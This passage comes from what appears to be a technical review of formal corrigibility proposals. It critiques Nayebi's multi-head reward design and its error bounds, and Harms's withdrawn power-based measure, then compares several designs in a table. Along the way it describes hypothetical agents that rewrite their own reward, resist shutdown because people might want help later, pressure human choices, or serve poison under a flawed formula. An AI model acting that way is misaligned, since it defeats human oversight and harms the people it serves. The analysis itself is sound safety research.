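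Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements in a class of environments where the agent can rewrite its own reward to something more than twice as high as any genuine one. The separate heads are meant to avoid this result. But their weighted sum is also a single function, and an agent that maximized its future total would have the same incentive to rewrite it. The protection seems to come from penalizing changes to the agent's values and from building those values in, which Nayebi also proposes.

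### Error bounds and longer runs

A learned system will only approximate these heads. Nayebi bounds the chance that it acts without permission, lies, or triggers the caution penalty. If the learned utility is never off by more than ε_model, and the agent's plan falls short of the best one by at most ε_ctrl, then

probability of failure ≤ C · (ε_ctrl + 4·ε_model),

where C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins. With the weights above, the margins are 10, 210 and 1, so C is about 1.1. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 5.5%. If both are 0.2, it exceeds 100% and gives no information, although 0.2 is tiny on a scale that runs from −1,010 to 570.

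When there are many rounds, the theorem also requires each margin to exceed 2·B_max·γ/(1 − γ). The discount factor γ sets how much the agent values the next round relative to this one, and B_max is the sum of the weights, with the last multiplied by B. In the 2025 appendix, Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights can't satisfy this condition when γ is 1/2 or more, and suggests clipping the rewards. But the definitions imply that the condition fails unless γ is below 1/9, because the margin for caution is smaller than α_4, while B_max is more than 4·α_4 since the first three weights are each larger than α_4. Hudson's grid-world agents used a γ of 0.95. Clipping every round's reward to the same range would also shrink the margins, so it couldn't raise the limit above 1/2.

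The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds, because it contains the sum of 1/γ^t over all rounds t, starting from 0. At γ = 0.1, ten rounds multiply it by about 1.1 billion. With perfect learning and planning, the bound would still be zero. For a learned system, it is useful only over very short runs or with extremely small errors.

The many-round game addresses desideratum 4 through an action called "spawn", which creates a new agent with the same five heads. The error bound doesn't mention subagents, so inheritance is an assumption about how "spawn" works. Nayebi's examples of ordinary actions include "write", which an agent could presumably use to produce a control program for a cement mixer without using "spawn".

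Nayebi's claims became narrower over time. In the 2025 abstract, Nayebi called the design the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility. In the 2026 paper, Nayebi calls it the first complete formal solution "in the off-switch game" and says that it isn't a ready-to-use solution for current language models. *The Oversight Game* (2025) repeats the broader claim that the framework "provably satisfies corrigibility criteria". Nayebi also proves that meeting Desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5 in this sense doesn't make an agent beneficial. For example, if an action is worth −2, a shutdown is worth −1, and the person approves everything, the agent waits for approval and then takes the harmful action.

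### Harms's withdrawn measure

Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thought it was a mistake to pursue the five requirements separately and compared doing so to growing an animal's organs one by one and stitching them together. In *0. CAST* (2024), the introduction to a series on corrigibility as an AI's only goal, Harms offered a formal measure and what seemed a better answer to the button problem.

The measure starts from a person's power, meaning how far their actions make the world fit their values. Suppose Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants always bring what she orders, she expects a value of 70. If she ordered as someone with random values would, choosing each dish equally often, she would expect 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 57. If the servants ignore her orders and read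 her wishes from her face, she always gets pizza, but her power is 0 because her orders make no difference.

An agent's corrigibility is then the power it adds, compared with doing nothing, multiplied by how similar people's values remain to what they would otherwise have been. In the three-step button case, Harms argued informally that such an agent would protect people's ability to give commands and then obey them. It wouldn't shut itself down early, even if it knew people wanted this, because it could no longer respond to a different command. It also wouldn't pressure people toward either answer, since their answer would depend less on their values.

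The agent has no U_N. It does useful work only because somebody tells it to, which requires more than one command and so a longer model. Harms found that averaging the measure over many time steps could make the agent refuse to shut down, because people might want its help later. Giving most of the weight to the present might fix this, but Harms left the details open.

In 2025 Harms withdrew the formula after finding that it rewards an agent for ruining the world. The fault is in how the formula subtracts the score in one case from the score in another. Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and values the preferred drink at 1, the other at −1 and poison at −10. In the first case, the order comes from the preference used to score the result, while the person's actual preference is drawn separately. In the second case, whose score is subtracted, the order comes from the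 person's actual preference.

| | Serves whatever the person orders | Serves poison if the order matches the person's real preference |
|---|---|---|
| First case, average value | 1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5 |
| Second case, average value | 0 | −10 |
| Power | 1 − 0 = 1 | −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5 |

The poisoner scores higher. Real people usually order what they prefer, so in practice they would get poison. The 2015 correction term had a similar problem. Because it subtracted U_S, it grew when the agent made outcomes after a button press worse.

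Harms still thinks corrigibility is a good single goal, but recommends keeping this formula only as a warning. Removing the subtracted term would stop the agent from gaining by causing ruin. It might also lead the agent to gather power whenever a command was ambiguous, because most values a person might hold would favor that.

### The designs side by side

In this table, "proved" means the author proved a formal statement under stated assumptions. "Changed in meaning" means a design could satisfy the author's version of the requirement but fail the 2015 wording on a reasonable reading.

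| Design | Desideratum 1 | Desideratum 2 | Desideratum 3 | Desideratum 4 | Desideratum 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman (2019) | Proved; changed in meaning if the new goal isn't to stop | Assumed: tampering must use up resources | Assumed, for the same reason | Proved for the agent's own reward function; argued informally for separate machines | Proved; changed in meaning, with a penalty added to the normal goal |
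| Wentworth and Lorell | Argued informally | Argued informally | Argued informally | Argued informally | Changed in meaning: U_N gets most of the bargaining power |
| *Corrigibility Transformation* | Proved for designated channels | Proved; changed in meaning, since free or profitable interference remains | Proved; changed in meaning in the same way | Assumed: the designer can list the forbidden actions | Proved; changed in meaning, since the agent plans as if it will refuse |
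| Nayebi | Changed in meaning: proved that the agent asks permission | Changed in meaning: proved if waiting never affects the switch | Changed in meaning: proved that the agent is truthful and cautious | Assumed: new agents inherit the same values | Proved for the task reward, after the other heads |
| *0. CAST*, measure withdrawn | Argued informally | Argued informally | Argued informally | Argued informally | Changed in meaning: commands replace U_N |
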